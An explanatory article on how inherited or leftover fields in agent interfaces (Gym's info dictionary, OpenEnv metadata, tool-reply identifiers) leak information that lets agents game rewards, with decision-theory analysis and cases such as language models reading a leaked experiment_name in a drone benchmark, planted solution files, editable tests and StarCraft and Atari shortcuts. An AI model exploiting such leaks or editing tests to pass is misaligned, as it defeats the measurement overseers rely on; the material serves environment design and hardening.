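# Inherited interface fields and schemas as unintended channels for AI agents

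## Agent interfaces and why their fields are reused across tasks

In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models run experiments to find out what brings down simulated drones. One model saw the value `deployment_zone_trap_env_shift` in the `experiment_name` field of a simulator reply and concluded from that name alone that conditions would change before the final test.

An AI agent is a trained policy or language model that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. Its interface is everything through which it receives information and acts, including the observation format, tools, files, network and any API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs). Much of what passes through an interface is in named fields, such as `reward`, `metadata` or `experiment_name`. Designers usually take these fields from a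 framework or an earlier task. A field is inherited if it is present because the framework, template or earlier task had it, not because the new task needs it. Many inherited fields are harmless, but some give the agent information that the designers did not mean it to have. These can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high score by exploiting how success is measured instead of doing the intended task.

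### The loop and the `step()` function

In reinforcement learning an agent takes an action, and the environment (the program that simulates the task) returns an observation and a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect more reward. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) gave this loop a common programming interface. A call to `reset()` starts an episode, and repeated calls to `step(action)` advance it until it ends.

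The environment always holds more than the agent sees. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, has a compact notation for this. The state changes as

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, u_{t+1}, w)$$

where $s$ is the state, $u$ is the agent's action and $w$ is a hidden setting that decides whether a certain operation really took effect. The agent receives only $o_t$, the reply to each tool call. Test cases and answers stay out of its sight even though the environment stores them. An unintended field breaks that separation by copying part of $s$ or $w$ into $o$.

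Gym's `step()` returned four values. Gymnasium, its maintained successor, returns five, which Farama Foundation's *Env* documents:

- `observation`, for example the positions and velocities of a pole balanced on a cart
- `reward`
- `terminated`, true if the task itself reached an end state
- `truncated`, true if something outside the task, typically a time limit, cut the episode short
- `info`, a dictionary (a set of named values) for diagnostics

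According to the same documentation, the last of these, `info`, might contain "variables that are hidden from observations", or the separate terms that add up to the reward. The standard call can therefore return information the agent may see together with information it may not, and the surrounding code has to separate them. Brockman and colleagues deliberately specified the environment but not the agent, which leaves that code to the user. In their sample episode, the agent receives only the observation. They also describe an "online learning" style in which the agent takes the observation, the reward and the end-of-episode flag as inputs at every step.

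OpenAI's early rules for Gym barred agents from learning from `info` in official evaluations. The 2016 paper does not mention this rule, but *Behavior Cloning in OpenAI using Case Based Reasoning* (Peters, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) reports that Gym's standards did not let agents use `info` to gain an advantage and left it to the researcher for development and debugging. Later Gym documentation loosened the wording, calling the dictionary helpful for "debugging, logging, and sometimes learning", and the Gymnasium entry lists learning without the "sometimes" and without any ban. Even the strict version was a convention among researchers that nothing in `step()` enforced.

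Learning code can also fail to use something in `info` that it needs. Older versions of Gym had a single flag, `done`, whether the task had ended or a time limit had run out, and recorded the difference in `info["TimeLimit.truncated"]`. Many algorithms need this distinction because they estimate the value of an action as $r + \gamma V(s')$, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The second term should be set to zero only when the task itself has ended. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports a large number of implementations whose writers did not know about the entry and treated all endings alike. The maintainers split `done` into two flags, one for each kind of ending.

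Whether a learner sees a value in `info` therefore depends on the wrapper, the layer of code between the environment and the learner. TorchRL, a PyTorch library for reinforcement learning, drops the dictionary by default. A user can attach a reader that copies chosen entries into the learner's data. If the user does not choose any, the reader copies all entries except those whose names begin with an underscore.

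### Tool calls and tool schemas

A language model acts by writing text, so its actions need a further convention. The harness is the software that runs an agent on a task, passes messages and records or scores the result. It gives the model a schema for each tool, a formal description of the tool's field names, types and permitted values. Here is an invented one:

```json
{
  "name": "search_flights",
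  "description": "List flights on a given date.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "route": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string"},
      "include_internal": {"type": "boolean"}
    },
    "required": ["route", "date"]
  }
}
```

To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and a value for each argument. The harness runs the call and adds the reply, called the observation, to the text the model reads next.

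```json
{
  "arguments": {"route": "OSL-LIS", "date": "2026-12-12"},
  "reply": {
    "flights": [{"id": "F1", "price": 212}],
    "metadata": {"task_id": "cheapest_fare_is_nonrefundable"}
  }
}
```

Suppose an agent has to book travel for someone who may need to cancel, and the test is whether it checks the fare conditions. The `task_id`, which somebody added to make the logs easy to sort, reveals what is being tested. A language model can read the English in the identifier the first time it sees it, whereas a small control policy that receives a list of numbers would need many episodes to learn what an identifier predicts.

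### Inheritance in a current framework

OpenEnv, a framework for building agent environments, reuses fields through class inheritance. (A class is a template for a data object, and a subclass has all the fields of its base class plus its own.) Hugging Face's *Core API*, part of the framework's documentation, defines a base class `Observation` with the fields `done`, `reward` and `metadata`. The `metadata` field is a dictionary that accepts any names and values. *Core API* instructs developers that "All observation subclasses should inherit from this base class." Hugging Face's *Concepts* repeats the instruction and gives an example in which the developer writes an observation with two fields, `output` and `success`, and the resulting object has five because it inherits the other three.

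The base `Action` class also has a `metadata` dictionary. Whichever action class the developer configured, the server also recognises two action types from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. One lists the available tools and the other calls a tool.

Whether a model sees the reward depends on how the harness builds the prompt. The step loop that Hugging Face recommends passes `result.observation` to the function that chooses the next action and `result.reward` to the function that learns. The server's reply also has separate slots for the observation, the reward and the end-of-episode flag. A harness that prints only `observation.stdout` shows the model just the output of a program the agent ran. A harness that turns the whole observation object into text prints every inherited field with whatever value it holds. The second method is tempting because it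 takes one line and works for every environment. The class definitions make this exposure possible, but they are not evidence that it happens often or that agents gain from it when it does.

Other designs are also possible. In Thinking Machines' training library, the corresponding class, *tinker_cookbook.rl.StepResult*, keeps `reward`, `metrics` and `logs` separate from `next_observation`. A carelessly written harness built on this class can still leak them, but only if its author refers to them by name or prints the entire result.

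### Why designers keep the fields

Developers reuse interface fields across tasks mainly because one training loop can then serve many tasks. Brockman and colleagues built Gym around a diverse collection of environments with a common interface, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the Gymnasium pattern as the standard for many environments and wrappers today. Wrappers also make reuse easier. For example, the Farama Foundation supplies a wrapper that adds the index of the current timestep to each observation, and a developer can put it around a new task without opening the task's code.

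Fields are also reused because they are useful for logging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that every run save its configuration, random seed, environment version and a short run ID, and that `info` carry task metrics and safety diagnostics. Its sample environment also puts a `scenario_id` in `info`. Recording these values is good practice because they help explain a result months later. But `scenario_id` is the same kind of value as the `experiment_name` that revealed the drone scenario, and it can spread to other environments when people copy the sample code.

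Interfaces also include extra fields for debugging and later analysis. *SVGym (SciVerseGym)* (2026), an environment for discovering crystals, has an `info` dictionary designed to hold more detail than the reward. Depending on the set-up, it can include the formation energy, indicators of whether the crystal is stable, and the identity of the software that computed them. Researchers can use these records to see why a candidate did well or badly, and to define other objectives. Defining new objectives this way requires some care, because a stability indicator that is harmless when the agent's job is to propose crystals would contain the answer if a later task asked an agent to predict stability.

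Developers keep old fields for compatibility even after the fields have lost their purpose. Brockman and colleagues promised to give an environment a new version number whenever it changed, because results from before and after the change would not be comparable. Removing a field from an observation therefore breaks scripts and prevents comparisons with earlier results right away. The benefit is hard to see unless somebody has already caught an agent using the field.

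### Precedents in ordinary software

Software engineers know the compatibility problem as Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright: once an API has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour, whatever the documentation promises. This is why a designer hesitates to delete a stray field that some dashboard may read. The law also fits agents fairly well, because training searches for anything in the interface that predicts reward, whether or not the designer meant it to matter. The fit is imperfect because Hyrum's law concerns large numbers of users over years, while a single capable model may find a stray field in its first episode.

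Security engineers have a more exact vocabulary. The 2019 list of API risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes two relevant categories:

- Excessive data exposure: the server returns a whole object and relies on the client program to show the user only the proper parts. Anyone who reads the raw reply gets the rest.
- Mass assignment: the server copies whatever properties the client sends into an internal object without checking them against a list of permitted ones. A user who edits a profile can add `"is_admin": true` to the request and become an administrator.

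OWASP's 2023 API security list merged excessive data exposure and mass assignment into one category because both result from missing authorization checks on individual properties. For agents, the harness often replaces the client as the only filter on API responses that contain more data than the task needs. These security categories assume an attacker, but an agent can use a field without hostile intent if doing so improves its score.

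### Fields, affordances and bugs

The two security categories separate what a user can learn from what a user can do, and the same distinction is useful for agents. An unintended field gives an agent information that the designers did not mean it to have, while an unintended affordance lets it take an action that they did not mean to allow. In the flight example, `task_id` is an unintended field, and `include_internal` is an unintended affordance if it is left over from a version of the tool for the airline's own staff. One interface can have both, as the drone simulator did. Its replies contained the revealing name, and it also answered requests to administrator routes that the agents had no legitimate reason to call.

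Software repositories often provide an affordance of this kind. *debug-gym* (2025) describes an environment in which agents repair faulty programs, and many of its repositories come with their own tests. An agent that can edit every file can pass the tests by changing or deleting them, so the environment lets users mark files as read-only. *debug-gym* presents this setting as a precaution against a strategy that agents might develop, which makes it a recognised risk rather than an observed case. Nearly every channel requires the same distinction between being exploitable, meaning that someone has shown it can be used, and being exploited, meaning that agents have used it unprompted.

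A field can be inherited without being unintended, or the reverse. OpenEnv environments inherit a `reward` field, which is intended when the designers want the agent to see its running score. A programmer who prints the answer to the console while debugging and forgets to remove the line has created an unintended field that was not inherited. Deleting the line fixes that bug permanently, but an unintended field from a base class will reappear in the next environment built on that class, so it has to be fixed in the template or the harness.

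Telling an inherited field from one added for the task requires the history of the code, and published accounts of leaks tend to describe the damage in more detail than the field's origin. Chen and colleagues traced their agents' suspicious knowledge to a leak of `experiment_name` in their own API and masked the name. The agents exploited this channel unprompted, but Chen and colleagues do not establish whether the field came from an older template or was added for this benchmark.

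## When an extra field changes what an agent does

An extra field matters if an agent can score higher with it than without it. Decision theory gives exact conditions for this. They apply to the best possible agent, so they only partly predict what real agents do, but they explain why agents tend to learn to use an informative field during training and how the same field can later lower their scores.

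### The model

The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent has to act without seeing the full state of its environment. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied methods from operations research to this problem. The definition that Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) use in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* has these parts:

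- a set of hidden states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- emission probabilities $O(o \mid s)$, the chance of seeing observation $o$ in state $s$
- a distribution for the first state, a reward $r(s, a)$ and a number of steps $H$

A policy takes the history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given that same history.

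To represent an extra field, split each observation into two parts, $o_t = (y_t, x_t)$, where $y$ is what the designers meant the agent to see and $x$ is the field. In the drone benchmark, $y$ would be the results of simulated flights and $x$ the `experiment_name`. Let $\Pi_y$ be the set of policies that ignore $x$, and $\Pi_{y,x}$ the set of all policies. Every member of the first set is also in the second, so

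$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{y,x}} v(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_y} v(\pi)$$

where $v$ is the expected total reward. An unintended affordance has the same effect, because it adds an action that the agent is free not to take. The inequality is only about reward as the environment pays it. What the designers wanted to measure does not appear in it.

Designers sometimes add such a field on purpose. Cai and colleagues study training with privileged information, where the learner can see the true state in a simulator during training but not afterwards. The designers know that the final policy must belong to $\Pi_y$. When the field is unintended, training searches the larger set of policies, and nobody has planned for the field to disappear.

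### A worked example

Suppose the hidden state is A or B with equal odds, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. The designers want the agent to run a test, which subtracts 0.1 from its reward and is right 80% of the time. An agent that follows the test result has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The interface also has a leftover field that the agent can read without a penalty and that matches the hidden state 95% of the time. Following the field gives an expected reward of 0.95, so the best policy is to follow the field and skip the test.

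Here are the expected payoffs for several policies, assuming that the test and the field err independently:

| Policy | Field right 95% | Field right 75% | Field random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Run the test, ignore the field | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Follow the field, skip the test | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Run the test and combine both as well as possible | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

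Using both the field and the test never helps here. An 80% test is too weak to overturn a 95% field, so running it would lower the agent's expected score without changing its answer. If the field is less reliable than the test, an agent that has both does best to follow the test, which is worth 0.7. The field alone is therefore the better choice whenever its accuracy exceeds 0.7.

This threshold is lower than the test's accuracy. An agent that relies on a field that is right 75% of the time earns more than an honest tester, even though it is wrong 25% of the time instead of 20%. The threshold also falls as testing gets worse. If the test were right only 65% of the time, the field would need to be right more than 55% of the time, so the model predicts more exploitation on harder tasks.

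Cai and colleagues warn that a student trained to copy an expert with privileged access to the hidden state may end up far from the best policy. In the example, the expert never runs the test because it already knows the answer. Its demonstrations therefore contain no tests, and a student that copies them without seeing the state can do no better than guess.

### Why more information cannot hurt an optimal agent

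In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. He called one experiment more informative than a second if a decision-maker can attain with the first every expected loss attainable with the second. He proved that this holds whenever the second experiment can be simulated by adding noise to the first, which statisticians call garbling.

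The field in the example can simulate the test. Flipping the field's value at random one time in six gives a result that is right with probability 0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6 = 0.8, exactly like the test. So the 95% field is at least as useful as the test whatever the payoffs are, even before counting the cost of testing. In 1951 Blackwell proved the converse, that a more informative experiment can always simulate a less informative one, but only for two possible states. Sherman and Stein later proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

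Deleting a field is a simple case of garbling, because anyone with $(y, x)$ can obtain $y$ by dropping $x$. Philosophers know a closely related theorem from I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

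These results hold only if the agent loses nothing by getting the evidence and draws the right conclusion from it. In Good's version, the second condition is that the decision-maker updates her beliefs by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule, on propositions she has learned for certain (Graves 1989, *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*).

### When the field's meaning changes

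A trained policy often fails the second condition because it stops adapting when training stops. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) point out in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* that Blackwell's guarantee "relies on the action being reoptimised at every posterior", meaning every belief the evidence might produce. They list a trained and frozen prediction model among the fixed rules that may not reoptimise in this way.

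Suppose that, after training, a developer changes how the system fills in the field, and the field's value becomes random. An agent that relies on the field now gets 0.5, while an agent that runs the test still gets 0.7. If the change instead swaps the two values, the agent that relies on the field gets 0.05. An agent that knew about the change could go back to testing, or invert the swapped field, and would lose little or nothing.

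The change is hard to notice if the agent gets no feedback after deployment. The agent could occasionally run a test and compare the result with the field, but a single disagreement is weak evidence, because the two disagree 23% of the time even when the field works properly and 50% of the time when it is random.

Training on a mixture of working and broken fields helps less than one might hope. If the agent cannot tell which kind it has, following the field earns more than testing as long as the field's average accuracy is above 0.7. The average stays above 0.7 until the field is random in more than five out of nine episodes.

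Information can also hurt when its meaning stays the same. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example of an agent that overreacts to a signal. A risky action pays 20 in one state and −30 in another, the two states are equally likely, and doing nothing pays 0. The risky action is worth taking only if the probability of the good state is above 3/5. The signal either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 9/16, which is not enough. An agent that overreacts and takes the probability to be 5/8 will choose the risky action. Its average loss works out to about 1.67, while an agent with no signal does nothing and loses nothing.

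Iqbal and Rainforth show that, for rules that depend only on the agent's belief, more information never hurts on average if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of that belief. Concavity means that replacing one belief with a spread of more extreme ones that average to it never raises the expected loss. Whitmeyer's overreacting agent breaks this condition at 9/16.

In imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, a field's meaning can change once the policy takes over. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on when the driver is braking, so a policy that brakes when the light is on fits the data well. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy itself has braked.

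De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in several standard control tasks. In the comparison condition, they left game images unchanged and, for tasks with numerical observations, filled the extra slot with random noise. In the video game Pong, policies with the extra information predicted the expert's held-out actions better but scored lower when they played. The researchers added this field deliberately, but the policies came to rely on it through ordinary training.

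They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which the extra input was the car's past positions, a natural thing to include. Adding this history lowered the policy's prediction error on held-out data (perplexity fell from 0.989 to 0.834). But on the road, the policy with the history drove little more than half as far as the one without it and had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38.

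Researchers disagree about what to call this failure and what causes it, and some attribute it to a shift in the data caused by feedback. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews the dispute and still treats the failure as an ongoing hazard. Each known case has needed either its own fix or new demonstrations from the expert during training, which are expensive. Reinforcement learning is less prone to the brake-light version, because the agent already acts for itself in training and a policy that never brakes would earn little reward.

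### Which fields can have value

A field's value of information is the best expected reward with the field minus the best expected reward without it. In the worked example, this is 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25. It would be 0.45 if there were no test, so the value depends on what else the agent can do.

Calculating the value requires the probabilities, which designers seldom know. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved how much one can conclude from the causal structure alone. They draw a diagram with a node for each variable, including the agent's decision and its utility (here, the payoff), and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. An arrow into the decision means that the agent observes the variable. If the agent already has the test result, the example looks like this:

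```
hidden state -> test result -> answer
hidden state -> field       -> answer
hidden state -> payoff
answer       -> payoff
```

The method depends on d-separation, a rule for deciding whether one variable can carry information about another once certain variables are known. Trace every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The known variables block a path in either of these cases:

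- The path contains a chain (a → m → b) or a fork (a ← m → b), and the middle variable m is known.
- The path contains a collider (a → m ← b), and neither m nor anything downstream of m is known.

Two variables are d-separated if the known variables block every path between them. A field can have value if it is not d-separated from the payoff when the decision and all its other inputs are known. The path from the field back to the hidden state and on to the payoff is a fork. Because the hidden state is unknown, this path is open, so the field can have value.

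A log label that the software computes only from the test result would be useless to the agent. The label's path to the payoff runs back through the test result, and the path is blocked because the agent already knows that result. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a system recommends how many calories to eat. The step count from a fitness tracker is useful to the system, but an estimate of walking distance based only on the step count adds nothing.

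Colliders are easier to overlook. Suppose a `sensor_id` field shows which of two sensors produced the test result, and one sensor is always right while the other is always wrong. If each is used half the time, neither the result nor the ID alone reveals anything about the hidden state, but together they determine it. A designer who checks only whether each field predicts the answer by itself will miss this.

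The exact theorem applies to diagrams with a single decision $D$ and to a variable $X$ that the decision does not influence. First draw an arrow from $X$ to $D$ if there is none. The diagram then allows $X$ to have value if and only if

$$X \not\perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not d-separated from", $U^D$ is the utility that lies downstream of the decision, and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is everything the agent observes when deciding. The restriction to downstream utility is there because an agent gains nothing by predicting a reward it cannot affect. It is also essential to leave $X$ out of the known variables. Everitt and colleagues note that an earlier version of the criterion, taken literally, left it in and would therefore have missed useful observations.

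By the theorem, a field that is d-separated from the utility has no value, whatever the probabilities are. A field that is not d-separated has value under at least one set of probabilities, but not necessarily the real ones. In the example, a field that is right 60% of the time is not d-separated from the utility, yet it adds no value alongside the test that is right 80% of the time.

Removing one field can make another useful. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a university uses a model to predict students' grades from the high school they attended. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade. When the model has the school, race adds no information, although the predictions still depend on race through the school. If the university withholds the school, a model with access to race may be able to use it to improve its predictions.

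By a simpler criterion for unintended affordances, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. An editable test file is on such a path if the score depends on the tests.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is, require knowing the causal relations beforehand, and cannot easily express relations that change over time. The failure of a field after training therefore has to be analysed separately.

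### Two routes to exploitation

An agent can learn to use a valuable field without understanding it, if it meets the same correlation between the field and reward often enough in training. A well-known example of this mechanism comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game, although the agents there exploited a regularity in the level design rather than an interface field. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents received a reward of 10 in training for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents tended to miss it and run to the end. They had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training.

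More varied training weakened the habit. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in it. Slightly weakening the correlation between the coin and the end of the level was enough, perhaps because the coin predicted the reward perfectly and took no extra effort to use. In the worked example, doing the task as intended takes more effort and is unreliable, so the field keeps its advantage for much longer. Interface fields can also supply this kind of correlation, as with StarCraft policies that act on little more than a step counter.

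A language model can also understand a field from its name, without any training on the task. The model in the drone benchmark recognised the coming change of conditions this way. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happened and how much it helped. Across the 13 affected models, agents repeated the hidden scenario name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of trials. Access to the name raised the drones' survival by 9 to 28 percentage points depending on the model, with a mean of 18.5. For GLM-5.1, survival rose from 66% to 94%. These figures estimate how much the field helps real agents, and an optimal agent might gain more.

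The difference matters when looking for the cause. If developers replace a field's name and values with meaningless but consistent codes, a model that relied on their English meaning loses the information at once, but an agent in training can learn the codes as easily as it learned the words. A field whose value is different in every episode has no stable correlation for an agent to learn in training, but a language model may still be able to read it.

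A model that understands a name can also be misled by it. An inherited field may still hold a value from its original task, and a model that trusts an outdated `experiment_name` will prepare for the wrong problem. This resembles Whitmeyer's overreaction, since the agent would have done better to give the name less weight.

### Search costs, instructions and learned norms

The theory assumes that the agent sees the field, recognises its relevance and cares only about reward. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested the first two assumptions by placing complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks without telling the agents. Unlike inherited fields, these solutions were added deliberately.

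On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, the help text listed a command that returned the complete solution. Agents saw this text in over 90% of runs but used the command in fewer than 7%. An optimal agent would have used it almost every time. The tested models date from 2025, so stronger models may behave differently.

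The agents mostly failed to recognize that the solution was relevant. Engländer and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning in runs where an agent saw the solution and left it alone. They found no case in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which it preferred to solve the task by itself. A more explicit filename did not help either. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, agents used a file named as the solution to the specific task about as little as one called `SOLUTION.sh`. In the drone results, which seem to point the other way, the revealing name was itself the information, whereas an agent must open a solution file to benefit from it.

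Extra steps reduced use further. On Terminal-Bench, one model used a plain solution file in 37% of runs. The rate fell to 20% when the file was encrypted and came with a decryption guide, and to 25% when it was mixed with 50 wrong copies and a checksum identified the right one. In the worked example, if the effort of reading the field subtracts $k$ from its payoff, the field beats the test only when $0.95 - k > 0.7$, so $k$ must be below 0.25. An agent that does not know whether a useful field exists has less reason to look. If one interface in ten has such a field, it is worth searching only when $k$ is below 0.025. Experience with leaky environments could teach an agent to expect such fields and so make it more likely to search.

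Instructions also change behaviour in ways the basic model does not capture. Telling the agent to explore and to investigate every file it found raised its use of the planted solution from 23% to 37%, and telling it to run the file raised use to 95%, even though these instructions did not change the solution's value.

An instruction can also discourage an agent from using the field, as can a norm the model learned in training, such as not taking answers from an answer key. The theory can represent both as a penalty for using the field. In the worked example, any penalty above 0.25 would make an optimal agent run the test instead. But the size of the penalty has to be measured by experiment, because the weight a particular model gives to an instruction or norm can't be inferred from the interface or the reward.

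## Step counters, identity codes and other observation fields in reinforcement learning

Policies trained from scratch by reinforcement learning have no instructions or learned norms to discourage them from using a field to skip the intended skill. These fields are often plain numbers, such as a step counter, a code for the unit that the policy controls, or a record of its last action. In some of the best-known cases, however, the environment's predictability mattered more than the field.

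### StarCraft battles without observations

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 battle scenarios from the game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one army unit and sees only its surroundings, and many researchers have used the benchmark to test how well agents cooperate with partial information. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether agents needed the observations at all. They trained two kinds of policy:

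- One received only the time step and an agent ID, a code for the unit that the policy controls.
- The other received the usual SMAC observation with the time step appended.

Ellis and colleagues added the time step to the usual observation themselves, so it was not a field inherited from SMAC. The agent ID is an ordinary option in their training code. Both kinds of policy also received SMAC's list of currently available actions, which can carry some information about the battle.

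A policy that sees little except the time step can only play back a fixed schedule of actions. Ellis and colleagues tried this with two standard learning algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, using QMIX only on the maps that MAPPO had not completely solved this way. They published the win rates as curves, which fall into these groups (most map names list the units, so `8m_vs_9m` is eight marines against nine):

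| Result without observations | Maps |
|---|---|
| As good as with full observations | `2s3z`, `3s5z`, `1c3s5z`, `bane_vs_bane` |
| High win rates, but well below full observations | `8m_vs_9m`, `27m_vs_30m` |
| Good win rates with QMIX | `MMM2`, `2c_vs_64zg` |
| No good policy with either algorithm | `5m_vs_6m`, `6h_vs_8z`, `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, `corridor` |

Without observations, MAPPO learned nothing on `2c_vs_64zg`, but QMIX did well. One algorithm's failure in this test therefore doesn't prove that a map requires observations, because another might find a schedule that works.

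The cause was too little randomness. Each scenario had the same units in the same starting positions every time. If the outcome of every action is also fixed, the situation at step 40 depends only on the actions taken in steps 1 to 39, so a fixed schedule of actions can do as well as a policy that uses its observations. Removing the time step from the observations would not have solved this, because a policy with memory can count steps.

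These policies had to rely on the time step, so their success shows that agents could exploit the shortcut. A second experiment gives some indirect evidence on whether ordinary SMAC agents did so. Ellis and colleagues trained a new network to predict the Q-values (estimates of future reward) of agents that QMIX had trained with full observations, but they blanked out some of the new network's input fields. This is a kind of field ablation, in which researchers remove, mask or scramble a field and measure what changes. With every field blanked out, the new network could still predict the Q-values from the time step. Its error was 5% to 10% of the average Q-value for most of an episode and about 15% at its peak. The agents' estimates therefore depended little on what was happening in the particular battle, although the experiment did not measure how blanking out the fields would have changed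 their play.

SMACv2, the replacement benchmark, made three changes:

- **Teams:** each episode draws its units at random from three types.
- **Starting positions:** the two armies start either as random mirror images of each other or with the agents in the centre and enemies around them.
- **Ranges:** each unit type has its own sight and attack range, where the old benchmark gave all types the same ones.

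The new observations also include the unit's own map coordinates and the direction it is facing, so this hardening (changing an environment to close off a shortcut) added information instead of removing it. Policies without observations failed to learn a good strategy on any SMACv2 map. Blanking out every field raised the prediction error by at least 12% of the average Q-value on the new maps, compared with at most 7% on the old ones. When Ellis and colleagues removed the random starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of battles.

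### Agents that need no fields at all

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues removed even the time step. In their Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action and guess the others' choices, and they share a reward for correct guesses. Normally each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours. Agents that saw nothing scored 8.9 to 9.2, close to the 9.6 to 10.0 of agents that could see. All the agents had settled on fixed habits their partners could rely on.

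The habits stopped working when Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed their own cycles of actions. Every kind of agent then scored between 4.0 and 4.8. When the researchers instead trained agents with such partners from the beginning, agents with memory learned to follow the cycles, and blind agents failed. The learning algorithm could therefore produce the intended skill, but the original task did not require it.

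Blind agents also earned non-trivial returns in some versions of MaBrax, a benchmark where several agents control different parts of one robot's body. Auditing the observation for suspicious fields would not reveal this problem, because these agents had no fields to misuse.

A later and larger audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), examined 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. All the trained policies acted partly on their history, but memory significantly improved the score in only 16 scenarios. These included all 12 maps from SMAX, a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft tasks, with nine old-style maps and three SMACv2-style maps. One agent's private information helped to predict a teammate's actions on six of the nine old-style maps and two of the three SMACv2-style maps, so the redesign brought no improvement on this measure.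 Three maps are too few to settle the point, and the results depend on the algorithms that trained the policies.

*GlobeDiff* (2026), which proposes a method for inferring hidden information, describes SMAC as poorly suited to studying partial observability. Its experiments therefore use versions of SMAC and SMACv2 whose observations leave out the enemy's unit types and hit points.

### Memorised action sequences in Atari games

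The Arcade Learning Environment lets agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console with no source of randomness. The emulator inherited this property, so each game starts in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same result.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues describe the Brute, an algorithm some of them had designed to exploit deterministic games. It keeps a tree of all the sequences of actions and observations it has tried. One attempt is enough to learn exactly what score a sequence earns, because repeating it would give the same result. The Brute replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one, so it never has to work out what is happening on the screen. In an earlier evaluation under different rules, it beat the best learning method of the time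 on 45 of 55 games.

To stop this, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At every step the emulator ignores the agent's new choice with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the previous action:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They recommend $\varsigma = 0.25$. A new action then takes effect immediately 75% of the time, and the average delay is only a third of a frame. But over thousands of frames these delays almost always make games play out differently, so a memorised sequence of actions soon stops matching the state of the game.

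The table gives average scores without and with sticky actions. DQN is a deep learning method, and Sarsa is a simpler learner that uses hand-designed image features.

| Game | Brute | DQN | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 | 4,173 → 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 | 2,098 → 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.2 → 31.6 | 32.1 → 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 | 1,340 → 1,204 |
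| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 | 723 → 583 |

Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. This is clearly right for DQN, but Sarsa lost nearly a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders, which could mean that it relied slightly on determinism or that the games had become harder.

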